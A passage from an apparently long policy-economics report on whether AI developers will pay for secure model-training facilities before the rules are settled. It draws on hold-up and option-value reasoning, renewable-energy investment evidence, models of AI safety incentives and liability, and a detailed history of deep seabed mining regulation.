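A published rule would end the company's uncertainty about recognition but leave the company exposed to hold-up, the risk that somebody imposes worse terms once the money is sunk. In the example, a recognised facility is worth 180 and costs 100 to build, so before building, the company would accept conditions costing it up to 80. After building, it would accept conditions costing up to 140, because closing the facility would leave it with only 40. The difference of 60 is the sunk cost.

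Once the facility is built, a regulator under political pressure could add inspection fees or shorten the licence, and the owner would comply. If the company expects these new conditions to cost it 100, it will not build a facility worth 80, even if the regulator has already approved the design. Waiting for the rule does not solve this problem. The company needs security of tenure, such as a fixed licence term that a court will enforce.

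Politicians can hurt early investors without changing any rule. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, cast doubt on the EU's emissions trading system, which makes companies hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The Wuppertal Institute's *EU ETS The Price of Uncertainty* describes how the carbon price and the shares of a steelmaker and a cement company reacted, even though the remarks did not immediately change the market's fundamentals. The institute argues that such remarks weaken the business case of companies that invested early.

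Customers can also take advantage of a developer that has already invested. If a defence agency is the only other buyer for a shielded building, the agency can wait until the developer is desperate to sell and then offer very little.

### Reasons to move first

Some benefits of building early don't depend on what the regulator decides, so the company can count them towards the 30. A secure site protects revenue the company could lose if someone stole its model and undercut it. The site may also attract customers who handle confidential information, and it may reduce the damages the company expects to pay. Suppose that during the wait the site would prevent losses of 12 from theft, bring in 8 from these customers and save 4 in expected damages. The total of 24 is too little to justify building early if the company can recover only 40 in the bad case, but enough if it can recover 70.

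Building first may also raise the chance of recognition, because a regulator writing a standard when few such sites exist might well start from one it can visit. If the chance rises from one in two to more than five in seven, building first is better than waiting, even if the facility earns nothing in the meantime. At exactly five in seven, building yields 40 on average, the same as waiting at the original odds.

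But an early investor that influences a standard can also weaken it. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Stefan Lutz, Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, 2000) models a market with a high-quality and a low-quality producer. If the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the minimum, it chooses one that leads the regulator to set a lower minimum than it otherwise would, which can leave society worse off. An AI developer could do something similar by building a site that was better than its rivals' but short of what a strict regulator would have demanded.

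Companies sometimes invest to prevent a rule altogether. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Steven Hackett argue that because campaigning for a law takes money and effort, an industry can prevent one by cleaning up enough that the remaining improvement isn't worth campaigning for. The industry spends less than the law would have required, and the public avoids the money and effort of a campaign. They tested the idea on American data on toxic chemical releases and found that companies cut releases more where membership of conservation groups, the paper's measure of the threat of regulation, had grown.

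This motive depends on a believable threat. It also gives a company reason to spend on measures that campaigners and legislators can easily see, such as a published safety plan, over those that are harder to see, such as better shielding inside a wall.

### What power companies did

Electricity provides some of the best evidence on how companies behave under uncertain rules, because power plants are expensive, last for decades and are hard to move. Many American states have adopted renewable portfolio standards, which require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. Similar standards led to very different amounts of construction. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) examines whether companies invested less in states that they expected to change policy.

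Nobody can observe such expectations directly, so Fabrizio used each state's record on a different policy. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. A company might reasonably trust these eight less when they promised to support renewable power. Fabrizio used difference-in-differences to compare how much construction changed after a renewable standard in states that had repealed restructuring and in states that had not.

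*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio 2011), an earlier presentation of the work, gives figures for 49 states between 1990 and 2010. Among states that adopted a renewable standard, new renewable capacity rose from about 28 megawatts a year to 204 in those with no repeal, but only from 45 to 108 in those with one. The difference between the two increases remained statistically significant after Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, the size of the state's economy and its politics.

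Access to buyers in other states also seems to have mattered. In states with a repeal, unmet demand from the state's own standard added hardly any construction, while unmet demand from elsewhere in the region affected construction about as much as it did in states without a repeal. A wind farm that can sell power to other states keeps more of its value if its home state changes the rules, just as the facility in the example is a safer purchase when the company can recover 70.

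Eight states make a small sample, and a state that repeals one law may differ from its neighbours in other ways. Fabrizio looked for such differences and found none that would explain the result. The result also held when Fabrizio predicted repeals from features of a state's institutions, such as whether voters elect the utility commissioners.

Comparisons elsewhere offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Texas set a renewable capacity target in 1999, later raised to 5,880 megawatts by 2015, and had far surpassed it by 2010. Ontario aimed for 2,700 megawatts by 2010 and barely reached half. Holburn (2012) argues that higher regulatory risk in Ontario was one of the causes, though the two places also differ in wind, land and prices. Dolls, Link and colleagues reported in 2026 that firms that regard European climate policy as credible are far more willing to invest than firms that do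 not, and that this gap is larger than the full effect of the carbon price.

But uncertainty does not always delay investment. In *Regulatory Uncertainty*, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) studied German power companies under flexible regulation, where uncertainty was high and was resolved in sudden steps. The companies did not necessarily postpone their decisions, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify three motives for this: securing resources that would help them compete, using resources they already had, and relieving pressure from governments and other institutions. An AI developer might have all three if it wanted to reserve scarce secure hardware, already employed a strong security team and faced questions from Congress.

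That study shows that companies can have good reasons to invest before the rules settle, but not that uncertainty leads them to invest more. The type of investment also makes a large difference. Using German case studies, *EU ETS and Investment Decisions* (Hoffmann, 2007) found that the EU's emissions trading system was a main driver of small investments that paid for themselves quickly, but had only a limited effect on large power plants and on research. *The influence of regulatory uncertainty on investments* (Schwark, 2009) notes that investing early can bring a competitive advantage under the right conditions, and recommends option calculations like the one above to identify those conditions.

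Schwark also points out that before Europe opened its power markets to competition, electricity companies could recover the full cost of their investments through regulated prices. Frontier developers have never had that protection. They also have no rule already in force that obliges somebody to buy what they build, which investors had even in Fabrizio's least reliable states. So the American results may understate how much AI developers will hesitate over a building whose value depends on a licence, although a developer with strong reasons to protect its models could still go ahead.

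### Certainty without a reward

Suppose the government announces that it will never recognise the facility. The company now knows it would pay 100 for something worth 40 to it, so it stops waiting and abandons the idea. If the facility would also have prevented 140 of harm to other people, its total benefit would have been 180, and society loses a net 80 because the company had no reason to count that harm.

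Competitors can also use some safety work for free. Friedman (2025) points out in the Lawfare essay *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that one company's use of a software tool for detecting dangerous behaviour in models doesn't leave less of it for others, and that rivals can easily copy the tool once it is released. The developer that paid for the research therefore earns little from it. A guarded building is harder to copy, but rivals still benefit if it prevents a disaster that would have turned the public against the whole industry.

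In two recent models, companies decide how much safety to pay for when everyone knows the rules. Because no one is waiting for new information, any shortfall in safety must come from how the companies divide the costs and rewards.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency, not the provider, pays for the mistake. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers.

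Safety in this model depends on data. An agency's cost of serving a customer is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the remaining mistakes are, N is the amount of useful safety data behind the agency's version, and β sets how quickly more data reduces mistakes. Each extra batch helps less than the one before. The provider's data help every agency, but suit each agency's work less well than its own data.

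Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the agency but adds little to the industry's profit, because most of it comes from other agencies. For five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a given cost saving is worth about 2.3 times as much to a single agency as to the industry. If β is 1, each agency has roughly 50% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit, given the same contribution from the provider.

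This can still be too little for everyone else. Counting what consumers gain from cheaper services, the five agencies invest slightly less than the best amount. That calculation leaves out any direct harm to consumers from accidents.

Although the provider pays for none of the accidents, it has a commercial reason to improve safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it receives only part of what its work saves them. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, its data transfer moderately well (an exponent of 0.5 in the model), and the agencies still do some safety training themselves. It then gathers only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies fill the gap with their own data, so the chatbots are just as safe, but the industry spends more than necessary. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider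 to do more, but they don't, because each negotiates its own fee.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The economic model covers frequent, fairly small errors that customers notice and pay to avoid, and that more training data reliably reduces. It is a good reason to expect developers to keep fixing bad advice and offensive answers without a law, but a much weaker reason to expect them to build an SL5 data centre, because a customer such as a travel agency gains little from knowing that a foreign intelligence service cannot steal the AI model.

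*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. In the simplest case, a general developer builds a model and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use. The product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and in this example the two companies split the revenue equally. Each company pays the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

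Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each earns a profit of about 0.19. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. Although the product already exceeds this minimum, the developer can now do no safety work, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. With the revenue still split equally, the specialist receives 0.245 and spends 0.240, so it barely stays in business. The developer receives 0.245 and spends nothing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

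Requirements on both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without a regulator the same bargain would fail, because once the developer had reached 0.50, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer with a profit of only 0.125. The regulation works as a commitment device because it lets each company rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

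Weak rules may not always do harm. The fall in this example is only 2%, and Tsoy, who models competition between the specialists and uses a different cost function, finds that a minimum standard never lowers safety. But the possibility matters for proposals like Jeremy Howard's to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, because a weak standard that applied only to the businesses using a model could give its developer a reason to do less about safety.

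In the version of Laufer's model described here, customers also pay for every improvement in safety, which is why stricter rules can make both companies richer. If customers paid nothing for added safety, a higher minimum would only add to the companies' costs. Protection against rare disasters is probably closer to that case, so developers have less reason to welcome a strict rule about it than the model suggests. A rule that bound every developer would at least keep the careful ones from falling behind, and developers might try to get the same effect by all promising to pay.

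### Whether liability fills the gap

The law already gives companies a reason to count harm to other people, because victims can sue. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage its models caused would include the other 140 in its calculation and build the facility. Friedman argues that this breaks down for the worst harms because no AI company could pay for them. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and one estimate of the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States is $16 trillion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. It cannot lose more than it has, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing.

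Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, used company accounts to test whether each leading developer could pay for a $20 billion accident, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and found less of a problem than this argument suggests. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more money, if the accident had not frightened investors away. The figures are from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, and both companies have grown a great deal since.

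The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern disasters of very different sizes. Suppose a company with $200 billion faces a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its $200 billion, so its expected loss is $2 billion. It would refuse to spend $5 billion on a facility that removed the danger, although the facility would prevent twice that much expected harm. If the possible damage were $20 billion, the company's expected loss would equal the expected harm, and liability would work as intended. Trout's limit makes sense in a paper about insurance, but it does not refute Friedman's point about pandemic-sized harms.

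Even where a company could pay, Trout thinks other pressures matter more. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to rivals. A company can win customers by fixing a product that often makes things up, but it may not win any by preventing a disaster that might never happen. As evidence, Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have a higher priority. The survey shows that many experts think the field neglects safety, but it does not show which of these pressures is responsible. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, though this is a guess about two people.

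Victims would first have to win in court, which may be especially difficult for the harms that SL5 is designed to prevent. If a foreign government stole a model and used it in an attack, the developer could argue that the government was responsible. A developer that expected this defence to succeed would gain little from a secure site, however large its assets.

Friedman proposes making the whole industry pay for whatever a bankrupt developer cannot. Companies would then have a reason to watch each other and to share safety tools. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. But these measures mostly track company size, so a developer that spent $2 billion on securing its data centre would owe the same share as before unless the formula also gave credit for security.

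Insurance could make companies pay this year for the risk of a distant disaster. An insurer can charge careless companies more and refuse to cover those that ignore its safety conditions. But a company that knows somebody else will pay may take less care. Trout expects insurers to do the most good for rare catastrophes, where customers reward caution least and managers tend to be overconfident. Trout's paper recommends requiring frontier developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly, and forbidding each from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. A jointly owned insurer could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although that company did not finance the research.

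Such a requirement would itself need a new law. Existing insurance policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts and from the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit how much the insurer pays for any one claim. They do not cover most of the losses that an SL5 site would help to prevent, so a developer that built one today could expect little or no discount on its premiums.

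## Did deep seabed miners invest before their rights were defined?

Companies paid to explore the deep seabed and test mining equipment long before anyone had settled who could mine there, but after about fifty years none has opened a commercial mine. Their history mostly isolates one of the two obstacles, the lack of a settled right to mine. Miners do have a private reward, since they would keep much of the money from the metal they sold.

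Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized rocks that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt and lie on the ocean floor, four to six kilometres down. Many of them are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that lies outside any country's waters. The zone covers about 4.5 million square kilometres and holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). If a company finds a good patch there and its own government lets it mine, another government might still let somebody else mine the same spot.

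### Exploring while diplomats argued

During the 1970s, international consortia of companies surveyed nodule fields and tested ways of collecting the rocks, while a United Nations conference negotiated a treaty on the law of the sea. *The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act and the Third United Nations* (Willsey, 1981) lists eleven countries that were heavily involved in developing the technology, including the United States, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. All had invested large amounts in surveys, prototypes and trials, and Willsey judged that the industrialised countries could by then recover nodules commercially. But nobody paid for a working mine, which would have cost about $1.5 billion, by a 1983 estimate.

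The best-known expense of the period was the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, which cost more than $800 million. It was supposedly a seabed mining ship, but the Central Intelligence Agency had built it to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, so its cost was not a mining investment. *Howard Hughes and the Strange Legal History of the Ocean Floor* (Nelson, 2022) covers both the mining story and the submarine story.

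The miners had good reason to stop at trials. A 1977 draft of the treaty would have put the seabed under an International Seabed Authority, which would have regulated private miners and also competed with them through its own mining arm, the Enterprise. Private miners would have had to share their technology with the Enterprise and with developing countries. The draft would also have limited production to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land.

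A company could not even rely on the draft's terms, because the Authority would have wide discretion in applying them. Developing countries wanted the Authority's Assembly, where each country has one vote, to make policy, but by 1980 the industrialised countries had largely secured that role for a smaller Council. That year's draft gave the Council 36 members and reserved four seats for countries with the largest preparatory investments in seabed mining. A company's early spending could therefore help its government gain a say in how the Authority would treat the company.

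### The American licence of 1980

Members of Congress had proposed a domestic mining law every year since 1971, but the White House had resisted because a law might damage the treaty talks. President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act on 28 June 1980. Willsey attributes the change mainly to deadlock in the talks over how the Authority would make decisions, and to officials' fear that American companies would abandon the technology. The source for this fear is a congressman's speech in the debate on the bill. The companies wanted a law, so they had a reason to threaten to leave, but their complaints about the talks suggest that uncertainty was already making them reluctant to spend more.

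The Act created a licensing regime for American citizens and companies that wanted to explore or mine beyond any country's waters. Congress meant it to be temporary, until the United States joined an acceptable treaty, though it could become permanent if there was no such treaty. Congress also told American negotiators to seek a treaty that guaranteed access to the seabed without discrimination, gave security of tenure to companies that had started work under the Act, and let them continue without significant new economic burdens. Such a treaty would give a company that explored early some protection against losing its site or facing much worse terms under the permanent rules.

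The detailed rules took much longer. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that runs the system, issued rules for exploration licences in 1981 but did not issue rules for commercial recovery permits, which allow mining, until 1989.

Meanwhile, the conference finished its treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in December 1982. The Reagan administration refused to sign, mainly because of the seabed rules. It had already agreed with major trading partners to recognise one another's mining rights.

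### Richardson's twenty years

Elliot Richardson, a former chief American negotiator, thought this arrangement would never produce a mine. Nelson quotes his 1983 argument that American law could not create a right to a piece of the seabed that the rest of the world had to respect. Unless a miner had a generally recognised right lasting at least twenty years, Richardson wrote, "no rational investor will gamble $1.5 billion on a deep seabed mining project". The agreements with friendly countries did not solve the problem because, as those countries conceded, other countries had no duty to honour them.

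The length of the right matters because a mine earns its money back slowly. Suppose a mine costs $1.5 billion and then brings in $155 million a year after running costs, and its investors want an 8% annual return. Twenty years of income are worth about $1.52 billion at the outset, so the mine just pays for itself. Ten years are worth only about $1.04 billion, so an owner who lost the site at that point would be about $460 million short, even if everything else had gone to plan.

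Richardson was arguing that the United States should join the treaty, not reporting how investors had behaved. He also did not say that companies would spend nothing without a recognised right, and they had already paid for a decade of exploration. Exploration cost a small part of the price of a mine and gave a company information and perhaps an early claim to a site. The company could then wait for the law to settle before deciding whether to spend the rest, an example of the option value of waiting.

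### How Resolution II protected the early explorers

The treaty's negotiators also had to decide how to treat companies and governments that had explored before the treaty existed. They did this in Resolution II, "Governing Preparatory Investment in Pioneer Activities relating to Polymetallic Nodules". Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne (2002), in *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, call such interim arrangements an important part of the seabed package. Two of the three had taken part in the negotiations.

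To qualify, an explorer had to show that it had spent a minimum sum on this kind of work by a cut-off date, including some on surveying the area it was claiming. It could then register as a pioneer investor and receive an area that nobody else could explore under the treaty. When the Authority later began to issue permissions to mine, registered pioneers would have priority over all other applicants except the Enterprise.

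If the council planned to allow only three holiday lets in each street, a rule like Resolution II would give priority for permits to anyone who had spent at least £10,000 on a conversion before the vote. The homeowner with the garage flat could then start work early without worrying that a neighbour who had spent nothing would take the last permit.

In return, pioneers had to pay fees, keep spending on their areas and train staff for the Enterprise. Each also had to propose an area large enough for two mines, so that the Authority could keep half, already surveyed, for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Only the pioneer knew which half was better, but it had a reason to divide the area fairly because the Authority might choose the better half.

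Resolution II protected a pioneer's priority over rival explorers but did not fix the terms on which it could later mine. To mine, a pioneer would still have had to accept the production limits and technology sharing that the industrialised countries disliked, so it remained exposed to hold-up by the Authority.

### Better terms, but no mining code

The seabed rules kept most industrialised countries out of the Convention for over a decade. In the summer of 1994, with the Convention due to take effect that November, negotiators agreed to rewrite the rules. The 1994 Agreement ended compulsory technology transfer and the subsidies for the Enterprise, abolished the production limits and cut the application fee. It also changed the voting so that the main groups of countries could protect their interests in the Council. Nandan and colleagues consider the result a stable, market-oriented regime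 for investors, though Nandan was partly judging his own work, since he had chaired the group that drafted it. The Clinton administration signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Agreement or the Convention.

Exploration resumed under the new regime. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors. Some of the holders are governments or have government backing, so not all of the contracts count as private investment ahead of the rules. But they fit the pattern of the 1970s, since contractors used the right to explore that the Authority had defined, and nobody built a mine while the right to mine was undefined.

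The Authority has not adopted a mining code, its rules for commercial extraction. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, triggered a deadline that obliged the Authority to accept applications from 9 July 2023, with or without a code. A company could therefore apply without knowing what royalties it would pay or what damage it would be liable for. TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor* reported at the time that industrial mining was not expected to begin before the code existed.

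The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said in March 2026 that she wanted the code finished by the end of the year. A campaigner quoted in Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements. They included how to share the profits and who would be liable for environmental harm, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The annual session ended around the start of August without agreement. More than 45 countries now want a moratorium, according to a count by the conservation group WWF reported in blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026), so a miner cannot be sure the code will ever allow it to start.

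### The Metals Company changes regulators

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm listed in New York, has probably gone furthest in spending before the rules are set. Two of its subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts with the Authority. In The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), its chief executive, Gerard Barron, says the two spent hundreds of millions of dollars between them because they had been promised fair rules. Barron made the claim during a legal dispute with the Authority, and it made the company look wronged. But the company has done more than a decade of surveys, environmental studies and offshore engineering, which suggests that a private company can spend heavily on what is mostly research before it has a right to mine.

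In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company applied that month to mine about 25,000 square kilometres under the 1980 Act. NOAA then rewrote its rules so that an applicant could seek an exploration licence and a recovery permit at the same time. In January 2026, the day after the new rule appeared, the company filed a combined application for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres known as USA-A. Parts of USA-A overlap with areas that the company's subsidiaries hold under contracts with the Authority, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The company has also applied to explore a second area, USA-B.

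| | USA-A | USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| Right sought | Exploration and commercial mining | Exploration only |
| Area | About 65,000 square kilometres | About 122,000 square kilometres |
| Certification by NOAA | Decision expected by mid-December 2026 | Granted in May 2026, challenged in court in September |
| Environmental review | Follows certification | Formally announced in August 2026 |
| Final decision | Expected by the company before the last quarter of 2027 | No published date |

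NOAA certifies a seabed mining application before deciding whether to grant a permit, and some news coverage has confused the two steps. The headline of Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports an approved license, but NOAA had only certified the USA-B application, which allowed the environmental review to begin. The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) makes clear that the December decision on the USA-A application also concerns certification, although Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), a Reuters story from November, suggested that NOAA would decide on the permit itself by mid-December. By certifying the application, NOAA would confirm that the company has the money and skill to do the work and that its plan meets the legal requirements.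 The draft environmental review, another round of public comment and the final decision would come later.

The permitting dates have slipped even under a friendly administration. In the spring, the company expected the whole process to finish by March 2027, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In November, Barron was confident only that the company could have the permit within a year. NOAA had postponed the certification decision from October because it needed time to read more than 1,600 public comments.

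The company's plans for equipment have become more cautious too. At the end of September it had about $123 million in cash and available credit, and it had spent $19.4 million on operations in the previous three months. At that rate the money would last about a year and a half if none of it went towards a mine. The company and Allseas, its offshore partner, now plan to start with a simpler collection system that can meet the company's targets for the first two years, and to convert their ship to full capacity in the third. For processing, the company may use an existing plant in Japan until it has one in Texas, for which it is seeking federal money. If the permit never came, the company would have much less specialised equipment to write off than if it had started at full scale.

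### The Authority's response

The company's move to Washington put its older rights in doubt. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations by helping to mine outside its system, and much of the concern was about the two subsidiaries. The subsidiaries sued, the first such case to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process in the inquiry and to give both companies enough information to respond. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) points out that the orders are the first guidance from judges on how the Authority may use its discretion while the case continues, though they don't decide the dispute.

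Later that month the Authority extended the exploration contract of the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary, as PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reported. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported both the extension and the delay to the code. The company therefore still has a right to explore under the Authority, which has no rules for mining. It has also applied to the United States for a permit to mine, but much of the world may not recognise that permit.

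The orders of July 2026 make exploration contracts safer for investors because they mean a contractor can have a court check how the Authority treats it. But a fair procedure doesn't guarantee that the final rules will make mining profitable.

### Was it the law or the price of metal?

Competition from mines on land, rather than legal uncertainty, may have stopped the miners. If those mines could supply the same metals for less, even a perfect legal right would not have been worth using. In the earlier example, if lower metal prices cut the mine's income from $155 million a year to $120 million, twenty years of income would be worth only about $1.18 billion. The owner would then lose about $320 million on the $1.5 billion mine, even if every country respected its right.

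The negotiators of the 1970s evidently expected seabed metal to compete with mines on land, since they wrote production limits to protect those mines. The limits also made their treaty unattractive to miners, so the absence of seabed mines in the 1980s fits both explanations. The renewed interest since 2025 fits both too, because the American order came as demand for battery metals was growing. Legal 500 names three other companies that have applied to explore in the Pacific and cites reports of nine in talks with the administration. But applying costs little compared with building a mine, so an application is stronger evidence that a company hopes to get a right than that it is ready to use one.

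An auction on 19 November 2026 is a more direct test, because it took place in American waters, where no international regulator claims authority over the seabed. The US government offered two leases near American Samoa for 20 years, the term Richardson had asked for. Each lease gave an exclusive right to mine if the project passed further environmental review. Only one company, Wetstone, bid, and it won both leases at the minimum price of $3 million each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa* (2026). Together the leases cover an area almost the size of England, so Wetstone bid about $47 per square kilometre.

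The low price shows that a long and exclusive lease does not by itself attract much money. Bidders might reasonably have stayed away because of either the geology or the unsettled law. Van Dyke (2026), in *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*, is enthusiastic about seabed mining but concedes that the few nodules sampled there contain less valuable metal than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Three lawsuits sought to stop the sale, and three days before it a court ordered a more thorough review of the risk to endangered species.

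A mine probably needs both a secure right and a good price, and for most of the past fifty years miners could count on neither. Each problem makes the other worse. A company gives up little by waiting for the law to settle when metal is cheap, and it is slow to act on a rise in prices while the law is unsettled, because the rise may be over before the company has permission to mine. The record therefore supports Richardson's view that companies hold back from the largest investments without a secure right, but it cannot show that a treaty alone would have produced a mine.

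### The view that American companies need no treaty

The US government holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or sailing, so a state that has not joined the treaty can license its own citizens without asking the Authority. On this view, Richardson asked for too much, because an American company needs only a permit that American courts will uphold, buyers for its metal, and enough protection to keep others from interfering with its ships. In 2012 at least 34 senators, enough to prevent ratification, opposed the treaty, partly because they distrusted the Authority's powers. The American system has been slow, but it has at least produced a rule under which a company can apply to mine.

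Critics reply that mining under an American permit arguably violates international law even though the United States never joined the treaty. Legal 500 warns that companies could face lawsuits under other countries' laws as well as American ones. The 1980 Act lets people with an affected legal interest sue NOAA or a permit holder. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announces a lawsuit by two conservation groups, which argue that NOAA certified the USA-B application without showing the public the relevant documents.

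The Metals Company's behaviour suggests that it doesn't fully believe the American permit is enough. It has gone to an international court to protect its subsidiaries' rights under the Authority and has sought to extend one of their contracts. It may also depend on a processing plant in Japan, which has joined the treaty. Keeping the old contracts costs little and gives the company some protection if a later president reverses the policy or foreign customers refuse the metal.

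### How far the comparison reaches AI

Seabed miners and frontier developers both face large investments under unfinished rules, but they differ in ways that affect what can be predicted from the mining record. Most importantly, a miner earns nothing until it has an exclusive right to a site, whereas an AI developer already sells its models without a licence and can pay for safety infrastructure out of revenue. The developer also has less at stake in any single regulatory decision. A miner that loses its right after building its mine loses the income from the whole project. In the earlier illustration, a developer whose SL5 data centre never won recognition would lose about $2 billion, a sixth of what it had spent.

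This makes the developer's position easier, but it also removes a strong incentive to invest. A miner must eventually satisfy a regulator because it can't otherwise earn money from the site, while a developer can skip the SL5 features and keep selling. Miners' willingness to spend early in the hope of a permit is therefore poor evidence that developers, whose current business doesn't depend on one, will do the same.

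Exclusivity has no close counterpart in AI. A miner worries that a rival will take its site because two companies cannot mine the same nodules, but one developer's secure data centre does not stop another developer from building and using its own. A developer's security of tenure depends mainly on governments, as Anthropic found when the Commerce Department's directive led it to switch off Fable. Richardson's point about recognition abroad partly applies to AI. An American approval for a model would not bind the European Commission, which can restrict the model in Europe, just as an American mining permit does not bind countries outside the agreements of the 1980s.

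Miners and AI developers also get different benefits from their spending. Most of what the mining consortia bought in the 1970s, such as surveys to find the metal and machines to collect it, would have helped them make and sell their product. Shielding and guardrooms help keep a model from being stolen, but they don't improve the code it writes. A clear and lasting right might have been enough for the miners to invest if prices were good. A developer with an equally clear right could still decline to pay for protection that mainly benefits other people.

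Environmental research is one mining expense that resembles safety infrastructure. The Metals Company spent years studying life on the seabed before any regulator had approved a mine, although such studies recover no metal. According to Investing News Network, it has given the Authority's public database biological and geochemical samples collected between 2013 and 2022. It also used its environmental research to support its application to NOAA. The studies remained useful when the company changed regulators because any regulator would want to know what lived there. So a company will sometimes pay for protective work before the rules exist, if it expects to need permission and the work would be useful under several possible regimes.

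AI developers have less reason than seabed miners to expect that they will need permission. If Congress seemed likely to pass something like the MONITOR Act, under which a regulator would have to approve each new model, they would be closer to the miners' position. They might then pay for test methods, threat studies and records that any regulator would probably ask for. They would still hesitate to pay for a building that would pay off under only one version of the rules.

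Delay also has different consequences for miners and AI developers. Nodules will still be on the seabed in 2040, so a miner that waits loses mostly income and perhaps its place in the queue. Resolution II was meant to protect that place. AI developers don't queue for sites, so a similar rule for early AI spending would have to protect something else. A developer that waits leaves its model weights exposed to theft, and stolen copies cannot be recovered. If developers took this danger seriously, they would have a stronger reason than any miner to act before the rules arrived, though their accounts would still not include the harm to other people.

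The order in which mining companies spend is the part of their record that applies best to AI developers. The consortia paid for surveys and trials but stopped before building a mine. The Metals Company paid for exploration and environmental studies, and now that a permit looks possible, it plans to begin with a smaller system. Neither approach depended on the details of seabed law. A company with an uncertain right and an expensive final stage has good reason to learn what it can cheaply and postpone the remaining spending.

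Frontier developers are likely to behave similarly. They might pay for security designs, site studies and small pilot facilities well before a licence exists, but put off building a full SL5 training site until they know what it will earn them. The pilots would not be good evidence that a full site was coming, since seabed contractors have 31 exploration contracts and decades of surveys but still no mine.

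## What happened in other industries that needed expensive safety equipment?

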